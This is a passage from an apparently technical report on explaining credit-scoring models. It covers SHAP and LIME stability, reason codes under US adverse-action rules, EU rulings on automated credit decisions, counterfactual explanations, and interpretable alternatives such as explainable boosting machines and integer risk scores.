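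Blattner and Spiess argue that grouping similar features, such as different counts of late payments, removes much of the disagreement among the better tools. Their figures only partly support this. Sorting the features into 14 categories raised the overlap from 1.8 to 2.25. Sorting them by loan product raised it to 3.1, but with only four product categories, many of those matches could be coincidences.

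The same tool also identified different features for different models. With the best SHAP tools, the features identified for XGBoost and the larger neural network overlapped by 30%. This isn't necessarily a fault, since two models can reach similar predictions in different ways.

#### Finding a path to approval

The companies also had to suggest changes that would get each refused applicant approved within 12 months. Blattner and Spiess called this a test of usability.

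| Model | Average number of changed features | Applicants approved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 80% |
| Small neural network | 7 | 66% |
| XGBoost | 62 | 36% |
| Larger neural network | 137 | 27% |

The most successful tool for XGBoost found changes that would get 98% of applicants approved, but it changed 235 features on average. More than a quarter of those changes were outside the range the researchers had seen in real borrowers over a year.

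These numbers probably overstate how hard the task is, because a single action can change many features at once. Paying off a card lowers current utilisation, average utilisation and total debt. The applicants were also a random sample of those refused, and some were far from the threshold. Still, for about a third, the suggested path included none of the features that explained their refusal, so a correct explanation can be poor advice about what to change.

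#### Searching for fairer models

Lenders have traditionally reduced racial disparities by finding and then removing or changing the features that contribute most to them. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, as the study describes it, a lender may have to use a less discriminatory model if one meets the same business need.

The best tools could identify features linked to the disparities, but removing those features mostly reduced accuracy without making XGBoost much fairer. The model has hundreds of overlapping features, so it can use others in place of the ones removed.

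Automated searches worked better. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2022) describes three. One trained the model to reduce prediction errors and group disparities together. Another added a second model during training to detect remaining disparities. The third tried many combinations of features and settings without using race, and a separate team checked the results for fairness.

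With a cut-off at a 20% probability of default, the original XGBoost models approved about 56% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 78% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The fairest alternatives from the three searches raised the approval rate for Black and Hispanic applicants by 10, 11 and 20 percentage points, and the rate for white applicants by 2, 0 and 8 points. They also approved more people who went on to default.

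The searches typically raised the ratio of the two approval rates by about 0.10 and lowered the AUC by about 0.025. That drop in AUC is larger than the gain a lender with a good scorecard can expect from boosting. A lender can choose a smaller improvement in fairness with a smaller drop in AUC, and in this study even the fairer XGBoost models, with an AUC of around 0.85, were more accurate than the logistic regression. The improvements also persisted on data with a larger share of minority applicants.

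FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that the most powerful ways of managing fairness didn't depend on explaining how the model worked. Being able to compare many models matters more for managing fairness than understanding a single model.

The evaluation is now partly outdated, since its applicants date from 2011 and 2012 and its tools from 2022. Its models were also tuned far less than a lender's own. Newer studies have mostly focused on the narrower question of how stable the explanations are.

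### Where explanations fail

#### Correlated features

Most of these methods create artificial borrowers, and when features are correlated, some of those borrowers could not exist. For example, shuffling the number of payments missed in the past six months between borrowers can produce someone who missed three payments in six months but none in the past year. The training data contained no such person, so the model's prediction for them means little.

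Another problem with SHAP is that there is more than one way to average over an unknown feature. Suppose high utilisation and short files usually occur together, so that 40% of borrowers have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only high utilisation and 10% have only a short file. Consider a borrower with high utilisation and a long file, whose predicted PD is 10%. If SHAP averages over the file lengths of all borrowers, high utilisation contributes 3.7 percentage points. If it averages only over the file lengths of borrowers with high utilisation, the contribution is 5.2 percentage points.

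The original TreeSHAP algorithm would give 4.0 points if the tree splits on utilisation first and 4.9 if it splits on file length first, even though the predictions are identical in every case.

The best remedy is to explain related features as a group. Blattner and Spiess suggest this, and people also understand a group such as "missed payments" more easily than five overlapping counts. But someone has to decide which features belong together, and a group can hide a fault in one of its features.

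#### Instability

LIME can give a different explanation each time it runs because it draws new random variations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) examined a boosted credit model using two sets of LIME settings.

The explanations were consistent and made financial sense when the settings were well chosen. For example, the main reasons given for one good customer's low risk were the credit bureau score and having no unpaid instalments. If the settings were badly chosen, every run produced a different regression for the same person.

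Explanation methods that draw random samples can give different answers for the same borrower. A lender can repeat the explanation and adjust the settings until the answers stabilize. TreeSHAP doesn't draw random samples, so it always gives the same answer for the same model and borrower, though the answer can still change when the lender retrains the model. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, note that researchers have paid little attention to this despite SHAP's popularity in credit risk.

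LIME and SHAP explanations also become less stable as defaults become rarer. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2023) found this in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, using British mortgages from 2016 to 2020 to create datasets with progressively fewer defaulters. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

The type of model also affects how stable its explanations are. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on the German Credit data, with higher scores meaning more stable. The explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest, 0.71 for CatBoost and 0.65 for XGBoost. SHAP was more stable than LIME overall. *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring* (2025) concludes that predictive performance alone doesn't make a model reliable.

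Rare defaults make scorecards less certain too. The standard error of a range's weight of evidence (WoE) roughly triples when the number of defaulters in that range falls from 200 to 20. But a scorecard builder can calculate that error and merge the range with its neighbour to reduce it. A list of the top four SHAP features normally comes with no margin of error, so a reader can't tell a stable reason from one that would change with the next retraining.

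#### Harmless explanations of harmful models

Someone who wants to hide discrimination can design a model that produces misleading explanations. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in their 2019 paper *How can we fool LIME and SHAP?* They built models that checked whether a record looked like a real person or like one of the artificial variations that the explanation methods generate. The models discriminated against the real people and applied a harmless rule to the artificial records, so the explanations tended to show the harmless rule. One test used the German Credit data, with gender as the hidden factor.

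This attack requires deliberate deception, and it works best against an outsider who can only submit records and see the results. A bank's own validator can inspect the code and find the switch. The danger is greater when a lender buys a model from a supplier that keeps the details secret. The lender should then also compare approval rates between groups of real applicants, because the attack doesn't change those.

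#### Correct explanations of wrong decisions

An explanation can accurately describe a model that is wrong. Suppose borrowers with high utilisation and short files default at a rate of 6%, but the model predicts 12% because of errors in its training data. SHAP still gives each feature 1.75 points and the total still comes to 12%, so the explanation doesn't reveal the mistake.

Of the four methods, only permutation importance uses actual outcomes, and it measures accuracy across all borrowers, not for one person. The conflict ratio that Frohnapfel and colleagues proposed is more useful for questioning a single decision, but it can't prove a refusal wrong because the models it compares may all use the same faulty data.

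Explanations can still help people find errors in credit records. If the main reason given for a refusal is missed payments and the applicant has never missed one, the record is probably wrong. But to find systematic errors in the predicted probabilities of default, the lender has to compare them with later defaults, as it would for a scorecard.

### Finding faults during development

These tools are more reliable for finding problems in a model than for certifying that it has none. A developer who sees a strange result can investigate it, so the explanation only has to show where to look. In the FICO case study, partial dependence pointed the developers to the boosted model's change of direction at the edges, but it couldn't determine whether the change was real or noise.

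Bücker and colleagues give another example, in which a lender records whether more than one person is liable for a loan. In the past, applicants often added a second person because their own credit wasn't good enough, so these loans may have defaulted more often. A model trained on this history could raise an applicant's score when the second person is removed, even though the lender would then have one fewer person to collect from. A partial dependence curve would show this problem before the lender used the model.

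Developers can also find the borrowers whose outcomes the model predicted worst and use SHAP to see which features contributed most to the errors. If the same feature keeps appearing, they can check how the lender recorded it.

SHAP also helps with monitoring. Suppose the share of applicants with short files rises from 50% to 70% in the four-group example, while utilisation stays the same within each group. The average predicted PD rises from 8.5% to 9.5%. With the baseline fixed at 8.5%, the average contribution of file length rises from zero to one percentage point, and that of utilisation stays at zero. A validator can therefore trace the whole increase to file length, much as they could with a scorecard.

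Blattner and Spiess tested explanation tools on real data by applying their models to borrowers from a different period. The better tools identified features that accounted for a significant part of the change in predictions and performance. Others did no better than choosing features at random, so a lender should run the same comparison on its own model before relying on any of them.

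## Giving a refused applicant the reasons

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant specific reasons, whatever kind of model it used. The law doesn't prescribe a single method for finding those reasons, and two reasonable methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

### The duty in US law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and added the right to reasons in 1976. The U.S. Code's current *§ 1691. Scope of prohibition* gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Anyone who suffers an "adverse action" is entitled to a statement of the specific reasons. Adverse actions include refusing or withdrawing credit, changing the terms of an existing account, and offering substantially less than the applicant asked for. Refusing more credit to a borrower who is already behind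 on the same account doesn't count.

A lender can send the reasons automatically, or it can tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If someone asks, the lender has 30 days to reply.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act through Regulation B, which requires the notice to give the principal reasons for the refusal. A lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score or meet its internal standards.

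The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one that looks odd, such as the age of the applicant's car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

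Two of these rules can conflict when a lender uses a boosted model. If an incomplete application contains enough information for a decision, the lender can't give the missing information as its reason for refusing. But the lender also has to disclose the factors that mattered most, and one of those may be a blank income field, which a boosted model can learn to treat as a sign of risk. The commentary doesn't resolve this conflict.

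The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders that use credit scores to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of credit enquiries. Copying these factors into the notice doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, because the lender may have refused the applicant for another reason, such as low income.

#### The withdrawn circulars

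In 2022 the CFPB addressed machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03*. Its position, as summarised in the ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022), is that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons for refusing an applicant.

According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), if none of the common reasons listed on the bureau's sample forms is accurate, a lender has to change the form or write in the real reason. If an algorithm refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough. "Purchasing history" would probably not be specific enough either if a lender cut a customer's credit limit because of the kind of shops they used.

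The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

The duty to give reasons is still in force because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. Circulars are policy statements that impose no legal requirements on lenders, as the CFPB explains in *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars*. The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, but the changes concern disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, according to the US Government Accountability Office's review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

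Much of the 2023 circular also repeated rules that remain in the regulation's commentary, including the one against ticking the closest available reason. Lenders have lost the CFPB's explicit statement of how those rules apply to algorithms, along with its examples. The CFPB also looks less likely to enforce the rules, as it has dismissed most of its enforcement actions since February 2025, according to Morgan Lewis. State attorneys general and bank regulators can still enforce federal consumer finance laws.

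### From scores to reason codes

A reason code is a standard phrase, such as "proportion of balances to credit limits is too high", that a lender attaches to a characteristic in its model. With a scorecard, the lender finds the characteristics on which the applicant lost the most points and prints their codes.

"Lost" implies a comparison, and the commentary accepts two. The lender can compare the applicant's points with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results. Suppose an applicant with 85% utilisation and some missed payments has these points:

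| Characteristic | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Average, just above pass mark | Shortfall against all | Shortfall against narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation | −23 | 6 | −5 | 29 | 18 |
| Missed payments | −20 | 5 | 2 | 25 | 22 |
| Length of credit file | −6 | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Utilisation is the main reason for the refusal in one comparison and missed payments in the other, and the lender can use either comparison. So even when a model is fully readable, the main reason depends on which comparison the lender chooses.

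A boosted model has no table of points, but a lender can use SHAP values instead. The lender chooses a baseline and calculates how much each feature raises or lowers the applicant's log-odds of default relative to it. The lender then combines related features, discards those that helped the applicant, ranks the rest and looks up the reason codes for the top few.

Grouping matters because overlapping features split the attribution between them. In the earlier example with two indicators of missed payments, combining them ranks missed payments above high utilisation again.

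However, adding up the SHAP values within a group isn't always correct. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that SHAP can give a different value when it treats the group as a single feature from the start. Suppose a model adds 0.6 to the log-odds of default only if an applicant has a high card balance, a low card limit and a recent missed payment, and the baseline applicant has none of these. SHAP gives each feature 0.2, so the two card features together get 0.4. If the lender treats balance and limit as one group, that group and the missed payment get 0.3 each.

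Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as one group before calculating anything. Utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three alone would create an applicant who could not exist. The lender still has to choose how to word the reason, because a large value for the group doesn't show whether the problem was high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

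### How the baseline changes the reasons

The choice of baseline can matter more for a boosted model than for a scorecard, because interactions change what each feature contributes. In the four-group example, the borrower with high utilisation and a short credit file has a probability of default (PD) of 12%. SHAP can explain that figure in several ways:

| Baseline | PD of baseline | Utilisation (points) | File length (points) |
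|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all four groups | 8.5% | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Low utilisation, long file | 2% | 5 | 5 |
| High utilisation, long file | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Low utilisation, short file | 10% | 2 | 0 |

With the second baseline, high utilisation adds eight percentage points if it comes first and two if it comes second, which averages to five. With the third baseline, both borrowers have high utilisation, so it contributes nothing and file length accounts for the whole difference.

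All four explanations are arithmetically correct. If the lender approves anyone with a PD of 10% or less, the last two groups in the table only just pass. File length is the only reason for the refusal if the borrower is compared with one of these groups, and utilisation is the only reason if the borrower is compared with the other. If the comparison uses an equal mix of the two groups, each feature gets one point.

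Sudjianto and Burakov measured how often such choices change the main reason. They generated five sets of 300,000 simulated credit files, trained a boosted model on part of each set and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. They then explained 400 refusals per set by comparing each refused applicant with 50 who had narrowly passed. They did this once with 50 picked at random and once with the 50 most similar to the refused applicant, meaning those who most often landed in the same leaves of the model's trees.

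Using a different comparison group changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants. Keeping the same comparison group but replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered far more than the model's errors, at least for a model this accurate.

The table shows one applicant from the simulation. The contributions are in log-odds of default, so positive numbers count against the applicant.

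| | Applicant | Random narrow passes | Similar narrow passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card utilisation | 53% | 53% | 27% |
| Accounts 30 or more days late | 1 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Oldest account | 294 months | 81 months | 181 months |
| Contribution of card borrowing | | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Contribution of late payments | | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Contribution of file age | | +0.40 | 0.00 |

In the random comparison, late payments are the main reason and card borrowing doesn't count against the applicant. In the other comparison, everyone in the group has been late at least once, so the applicant's higher utilisation stands out. The researchers chose this case because the change was unusually large.

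It also shows that an accurate reason can mislead. In the random comparison, the second reason is file age. An applicant who read "length of credit history" on a notice would assume their history was too short, but this person's oldest account is more than 24 years old. The model counted the long history against them because the simulation makes a young file less risky when utilisation is high. Under the commentary, the lender wouldn't have to explain this.

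The random version is closer to the methods listed in the commentary. A lender that prefers to compare a refused applicant with similar applicants would have to argue that its results are substantially similar to those of the listed methods, which is hard if the main reason changes for a third of refusals. The full lists of up to four reasons probably overlap more than the main reasons do. Either way, the lender should choose the comparison group in advance, because choosing case by case would let it pick the most convenient reason.

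### Conditional weight of evidence

SHAP doesn't directly measure how much a characteristic reveals about default once the lender knows everything else in the applicant's record. In October 2026, Sudjianto and Burakov proposed conditional weight of evidence (conditional WoE) for this purpose:

conditional WoE = ln (odds of good, given the full record) − ln (odds of good, given everything except this characteristic)

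Suppose applicants with the same payment history, file age and so on default at a rate of 10%, and learning one applicant's card borrowing raises the estimate to 20%. The odds of being good fall from 9 to 1 to 4 to 1, and the conditional WoE of card borrowing is ln 4 − ln 9, or −0.81. (Sudjianto and Burakov use the opposite sign, so that positive means riskier.)

In the four-group example, the ordinary WoE of high utilisation is −0.29 for everyone, but the conditional WoE depends on the rest of the file. Among people with long files, learning that utilisation is high raises the estimated default rate from an average of 6% to 10%, which gives −0.55. Among people with short files, it raises the estimate only from 11% to 12%, which gives −0.10.

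#### Estimating it

Estimating the risk without the characteristic is the hard part. A lender could train a second model on the same defaults but leave the characteristic out, though Sudjianto and Burakov got better results by training it to predict the full model's PDs from the remaining characteristics. Actual outcomes are noisy, since a borrower with a PD of 20% either defaults or doesn't, while the full model's PDs are much smoother. The two models also tend to make similar errors, which partly cancel when the lender subtracts one model's estimate from the other's.

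The simulation has a known risk formula, so the researchers could calculate the true values. Across the six groups of characteristics, the typical error was 0.09 to 0.18 with the full model's PDs and 0.15 to 0.21 with actual defaults. The true values have a standard deviation across applicants of 0.51 for card borrowing and 0.78 for late payments, so errors of 0.17 and 0.18 are fairly small. For instalment debt, the standard deviation is only 0.10, and the estimate is little better than assuming zero for everyone.

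The method also found the interaction that the researchers had built in. The table shows the average evidence from file age among applicants with utilisation above 50%:

| Oldest account | True conditional WoE | Estimate | Ordinary WoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 48 months | +0.45 | +0.41 | −0.08 |
| 48 months or more | −0.25 | −0.23 | 0.00 |

Among applicants for whom file age made a material difference, ordinary WoE had the right sign for only 28%. This is a deliberately difficult case for ordinary WoE, so it doesn't show that young files are safer in real lending. The researchers also applied the method to the FICO home equity data, but the true values there are unknown.

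Ordinary WoE can also exaggerate how much a characteristic matters. In the simulation, utilisation below 20% has an ordinary WoE of +1.71, but its conditional WoE averages +0.49 for older files and +0.12 for young ones. Low utilisation is a sign that someone isn't under financial stress, but a clean payment history already shows much of that.

#### Why it can't replace the reasons

Conditional WoE isn't suitable for choosing the reasons on a notice. If a file contains two identical indicators of missed payments, each has a conditional WoE of zero, so a lender using it would leave out missed payments. For most refused applicants in the simulation, the conditional WoE values added up to much less than the total evidence against them. And a notice has to explain the lender's score, while conditional WoE describes the risk of default among similar people.

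It is more useful as a check on the reasons. For the applicant with the 24-year-old file, the true conditional WoE is −2.01 for late payments and −1.05 for card borrowing, so both are serious warning signs, whichever is listed first. For file age it is only −0.04. A validator who saw that figure next to the SHAP contribution of 0.40 would know that the applicant's file age provides almost no evidence about their risk, and that its place on the list comes from the comparison group.

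This check depends on an accurate full model, and the simulation didn't test an inaccurate one. It also depends on who is in the data. When the researchers calculated the true values for accepted borrowers only, the average evidence against refused applicants became stronger by 0.54 for card borrowing and 0.74 for late payments. The earlier approval policy had screened out many people with high utilisation or late payments, so refused applicants were being compared with unusually safe borrowers.

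### Counterfactual explanations

A list of reasons tells applicants what counted against them but not how much would have to change. A counterfactual explanation fills that gap with a statement such as "with utilisation under 40%, you would be approved". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed using such statements to explain automated decisions in 2017. The lender searches for the altered record x′ that is closest to the applicant's real record x and would pass:

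minimise distance (x, x′), subject to PD (x′) ≤ cut-off

The search works for any model. Anyone with access to the model can check the result by entering the altered record, but there is no such direct test of whether a SHAP value is right.

Many different changes would usually get a refused applicant accepted. If the cut-off is a PD of 10%, the borrower with high utilisation and a short file could pass with either low utilisation or a long file. Of these, the borrower can change only utilisation soon.

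Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan set out the main objections in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020). One is that features don't correspond neatly to actions. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also resets their time with their current employer, which the model may count against them.

Another objection is that the distance the search measures may not reflect how hard a change is for the applicant. To compare percentages with years, the search puts them on a common scale, typically by dividing each change by how much that feature varies in the data. Suppose utilisation typically varies by 25 percentage points and file length by five years. Cutting utilisation from 85% to 40% is then a distance of 1.8, and lengthening a file from two years to six is a distance of 0.8. The search would recommend the longer file, which means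 waiting four years. A lender could exclude file length from the search, but it can't know how hard paying down a card would be for a particular applicant unless it asks about their circumstances. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan see a paradox here, because advice that respects people's autonomy may require intruding further into their lives.

They also point out that the advice assumes that the model stays the same and that further improvement by the applicant never hurts. A lender may retrain its model before the applicant reapplies. The model may also contain a dip like the one in the simulated credit files, where some applicants with young files were safest at about 38% utilisation. If the lender told such an applicant to get below 40% and they paid off the whole balance, it could refuse them again.

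Their criticism also applies to lists of principal reasons. In both cases the lender chooses a few features from many, and that choice affects what the applicant does next. The two kinds of explanation can also conflict, as they did for about a third of applicants in the FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation.

### European law

In the European Union, the right to an explanation of an automated credit decision comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people and entitles those people to meaningful information about the logic involved.

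In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A credit bureau therefore can't avoid the duties that apply to automated decisions by leaving the final decision to the lender.

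In Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled on 27 February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. The Court suggested that a company could show how different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

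A company that considers some of this information a trade secret has to give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. European applicants can therefore ask how their data affected the decision, while a US lender only has to name the factors.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive adds a right specific to lending. When a lender's assessment involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to express a view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive's rules took effect on 20 November 2026, as Pitsilloudis (2026) reported for the Cyprus News Agency in *EU Rules Strengthen Consumer Protection in Credit*.

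This right is broader than the GDPR's in one respect. The assessment only has to involve automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the right by having an employee sign off each decision. The directive also limits the data lenders can use. They should rely on relevant information about a consumer's finances, and according to a European Parliament summary, social networks don't count as an acceptable external source.

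The directive does not specify how a lender should produce the explanation. Most consumers would probably not understand a list of SHAP values, and a reason code without a direction may not explain the assessment. A short list of reasons with one or two realistic counterfactuals seems closer to what both the directive and the Dun & Bradstreet ruling require.

### Whether applicants can use the reasons

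Experiments suggest that people like counterfactual explanations more than they learn from them. In 2022, Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne tested 127 volunteers using a simple system that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Some volunteers saw counterfactual explanations, some causal ones ("because…"), and others none. All of them then had to predict the system's decisions.

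Counterfactual explanations improved participants' predictions compared with no explanation, but no more than causal explanations did. Participants still found the counterfactual explanations more satisfying and trusted them more. A lender that only asked customers which notice they preferred could therefore choose one that didn't help them learn any more.

The participants also understood explanations about categories more easily than those about continuous quantities. Many of the most important characteristics in credit scoring, such as utilisation and file age, are continuous. So telling an applicant about "a missed payment in the past year" may be easier to understand than giving a threshold for utilisation, although the experiment didn't test credit decisions.

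In three experiments published in 2018, Reuben Binns and colleagues studied whether people found automated decisions, including loan decisions, fair. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when participants could compare several styles. Real applicants normally see only one notice, so changing its style may do little to make a refusal feel fairer. However, the participants were judging invented cases, and someone who has just been refused a mortgage may read a notice differently.

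## Models that are readable from the start

A lender that uses an interpretable model doesn't need a separate method to work out how the model reached a score. Researchers and vendors disagree about how much accuracy lenders lose by using such a model. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes the best-known argument that they usually lose none.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely right. An explanation that always matched what the black box computes would be the same model, so the lender could use it and discard the black box. A simplified copy that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and the lender can't tell which one.

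An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model works. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts arrests from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model could imitate the first by using race. The explanation would then attribute the predictions to race, which the first model didn't use. She suggests calling such explanations "summaries of predictions" instead.

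This criticism applies more directly to LIME, which fits a simplified copy of the model, than to SHAP, whose values add up to the exact prediction. But SHAP values are still a summary, because they don't show how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

Rudin also claims that lenders rarely need a black box. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, particularly for structured data (tables whose columns have a natural meaning). Once an analyst has prepared the columns well, she says, simple and complex methods often perform about equally. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped more, because it exposed data errors that the team could then correct.

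Rudin also offers a reason why an accurate, readable model should exist. Suppose a lender accepts any model whose AUC is within 0.01 of the best one. Researchers call these models the Rashomon set. Lenders can't identify a single best model from a limited number of past loans, so the set is often large and includes models with very different structures. The larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin presents this as a theory and warns that the simple model may be hard to find.

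The weak point is the margin. With a few hundred defaults, chance alone can produce differences of more than 0.01 between models. A bank with millions of loans can measure much smaller differences, and in the earlier example a gain of 0.015 was worth €700,000 a year. Such a bank would choose a narrower margin, which would leave it fewer models to pick from.

Rudin accepts that readable models take more computing and expertise to build. She argues that for high-stakes decisions, using a flawed model is worse than doing this extra work.

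### One curve per characteristic

A scorecard gives points for each characteristic and adds them up. A generalised additive model (GAM) does the same with curves:

ln (odds of default) = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

Each f with one subscript is the curve for one characteristic and can take any shape. The last kind of term is optional and covers a pair of characteristics. A reviewer can plot the curve for utilisation and read off how much each level adds to an applicant's log-odds. If the curve dips where risk should rise, the reviewer can see the dip and check how many borrowers it is based on.

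The explainable boosting machine (EBM) learns these curves by boosting one feature at a time. It first divides each feature into many narrow ranges. It then fits a small tree to the current errors using a single feature, such as utilisation, adds a small fraction of the tree's leaf values to the prediction, recalculates the errors and moves on to the next feature. It cycles through the features this way, often for thousands of rounds. Since each tree uses only one feature, the software can add all the utilisation trees together into one curve, stored as a lookup table like a scorecard's but with many more rows.

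The pairwise terms come from a 2013 paper by Lou, Caruana and colleagues. Once the curves are finished, the algorithm estimates how much each pair of features would reduce the remaining error, keeps the best few pairs and boosts a two-way table for each. In the four-group example, the terms could look like this, in log-odds:

| Borrowers | Constant | Utilisation | File length | Pairwise term | PD |
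|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low utilisation, long file | −2.47 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.76 | 2% |
| High utilisation, long file | −2.47 | +0.33 | −0.33 | +0.27 | 10% |
| Low utilisation, short file | −2.47 | −0.33 | +0.33 | +0.27 | 10% |
| High utilisation, short file | −2.47 | +0.33 | +0.33 | −0.19 | 12% |

Without the pairwise term, the model makes the same errors as the regression in the earlier example. With it, all four PDs are correct.

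However, the same predictions can be divided in other ways. A constant of −2.57, curves of ±0.48 and pairwise terms of ±0.37 would give the same PDs, but high utilisation would then appear to add 0.95 to the log-odds instead of 0.67. Software has to pick one division by convention, so even a readable model's curves depend partly on a choice that the data don't determine.

Neural additive models learn each feature's curve with a small neural network that receives only that feature. GAMI-Net, which Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto introduced in 2020, also adds networks for pairs of features. It drops weak curves and allows a pair only if at least one of its two features has a curve. It also penalises pairwise terms that overlap with the curves, to address the problem that the same effect can be divided between them in different ways.

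*A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* lists EBMs, small optimised decision trees and constrained neural networks among the designs that appear to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

### Scores made of small whole numbers

An EBM can have hundreds of rows per feature. Sparse integer scores go the other way, with a handful of characteristics and points small enough to add up by hand. A lender could round the coefficients of a logistic regression, but Rudin says this tends to give inaccurate models. RiskSLIM, which she developed with Berk Ustun, searches for the best whole numbers directly:

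minimise average logistic loss + λ × number of characteristics used

RiskSLIM requires each coefficient to be a whole number, for example from −10 to 10. A characteristic stays in the model only if it lowers the average loss by more than a set threshold, λ. Finding the best model is hard because 20 characteristics with 21 possible values each allow about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations. RiskSLIM rules out large groups of combinations without checking each one. FasterRisk, from 2022, is faster but doesn't guarantee finding the best score. It first finds good sparse models with coefficients that need not be whole numbers, then scales and rounds the coefficients.

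An earlier method, SLIM, minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no predictions and doesn't produce probabilities. That makes it poorly suited to lending, where a model that never predicts default is right most of the time.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, optimise the value of the decisions instead. For a lender that refuses everyone whose PD is at least p:

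net benefit = share of applicants who are refused defaulters − share who are refused good borrowers × p ÷ (1 − p)

In the worked scorecard, the break-even PD was 12.5%, so p ÷ (1 − p) is one seventh. If the lender refuses everyone with utilisation of 30% or more, it turns away 800 defaulters and 4,000 good borrowers out of 10,000, and the net benefit is 0.08 − 0.40 ÷ 7, or about 0.023. Multiplying this by 10,000 borrowers and the $700 loss per default gives $160,000, which is exactly how much more the lender earns than if it accepted everyone ($360,000 against $200,000).

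Their method maximises a weighted sum of net benefits at several values of p, with a penalty for each characteristic used. They illustrate it on Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of 150,000 borrowers, where it produced this score:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Utilisation, rounded to the nearest 10% | 1 per 10% |
| Any previous late payment | 9 |
| Eight or more open credit lines and loans | 1 |
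| At least one real estate loan | −1 |
| Aged 52 or over | −2 |

A 40-year-old with 60% utilisation, ten open accounts, no mortgage and no late payments scores 7 points and has a probability of default (PD) of 2.8%. One late payment raises the score to 16 points and the PD to 26.8%.

The model's simplicity makes its risk estimates coarse. Everyone with 9 points or fewer gets the same PD of 2.8%, and the tenth point raises it to 14.0%. For some borrowers with clean records, going from 90% to 100% utilisation would multiply the predicted risk by five. The steps are this coarse partly because Chi and Birbil used values of p that were 10 percentage points apart. A lender that sets interest rates by risk would need finer steps.

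They also trained several models on three quarters of the data and tested them on the rest:

| Model | Characteristics | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 8 | 0.8415 | 0.0037 |
| Net-benefit score | 4 | 0.8413 | 0.0015 |
| XGBoost | – | 0.8388 | 0.0108 |
| RiskSLIM | 4 | 0.8136 | 0.0121 |
| SLIM | 3 | 0.5144 | 0.0647 |

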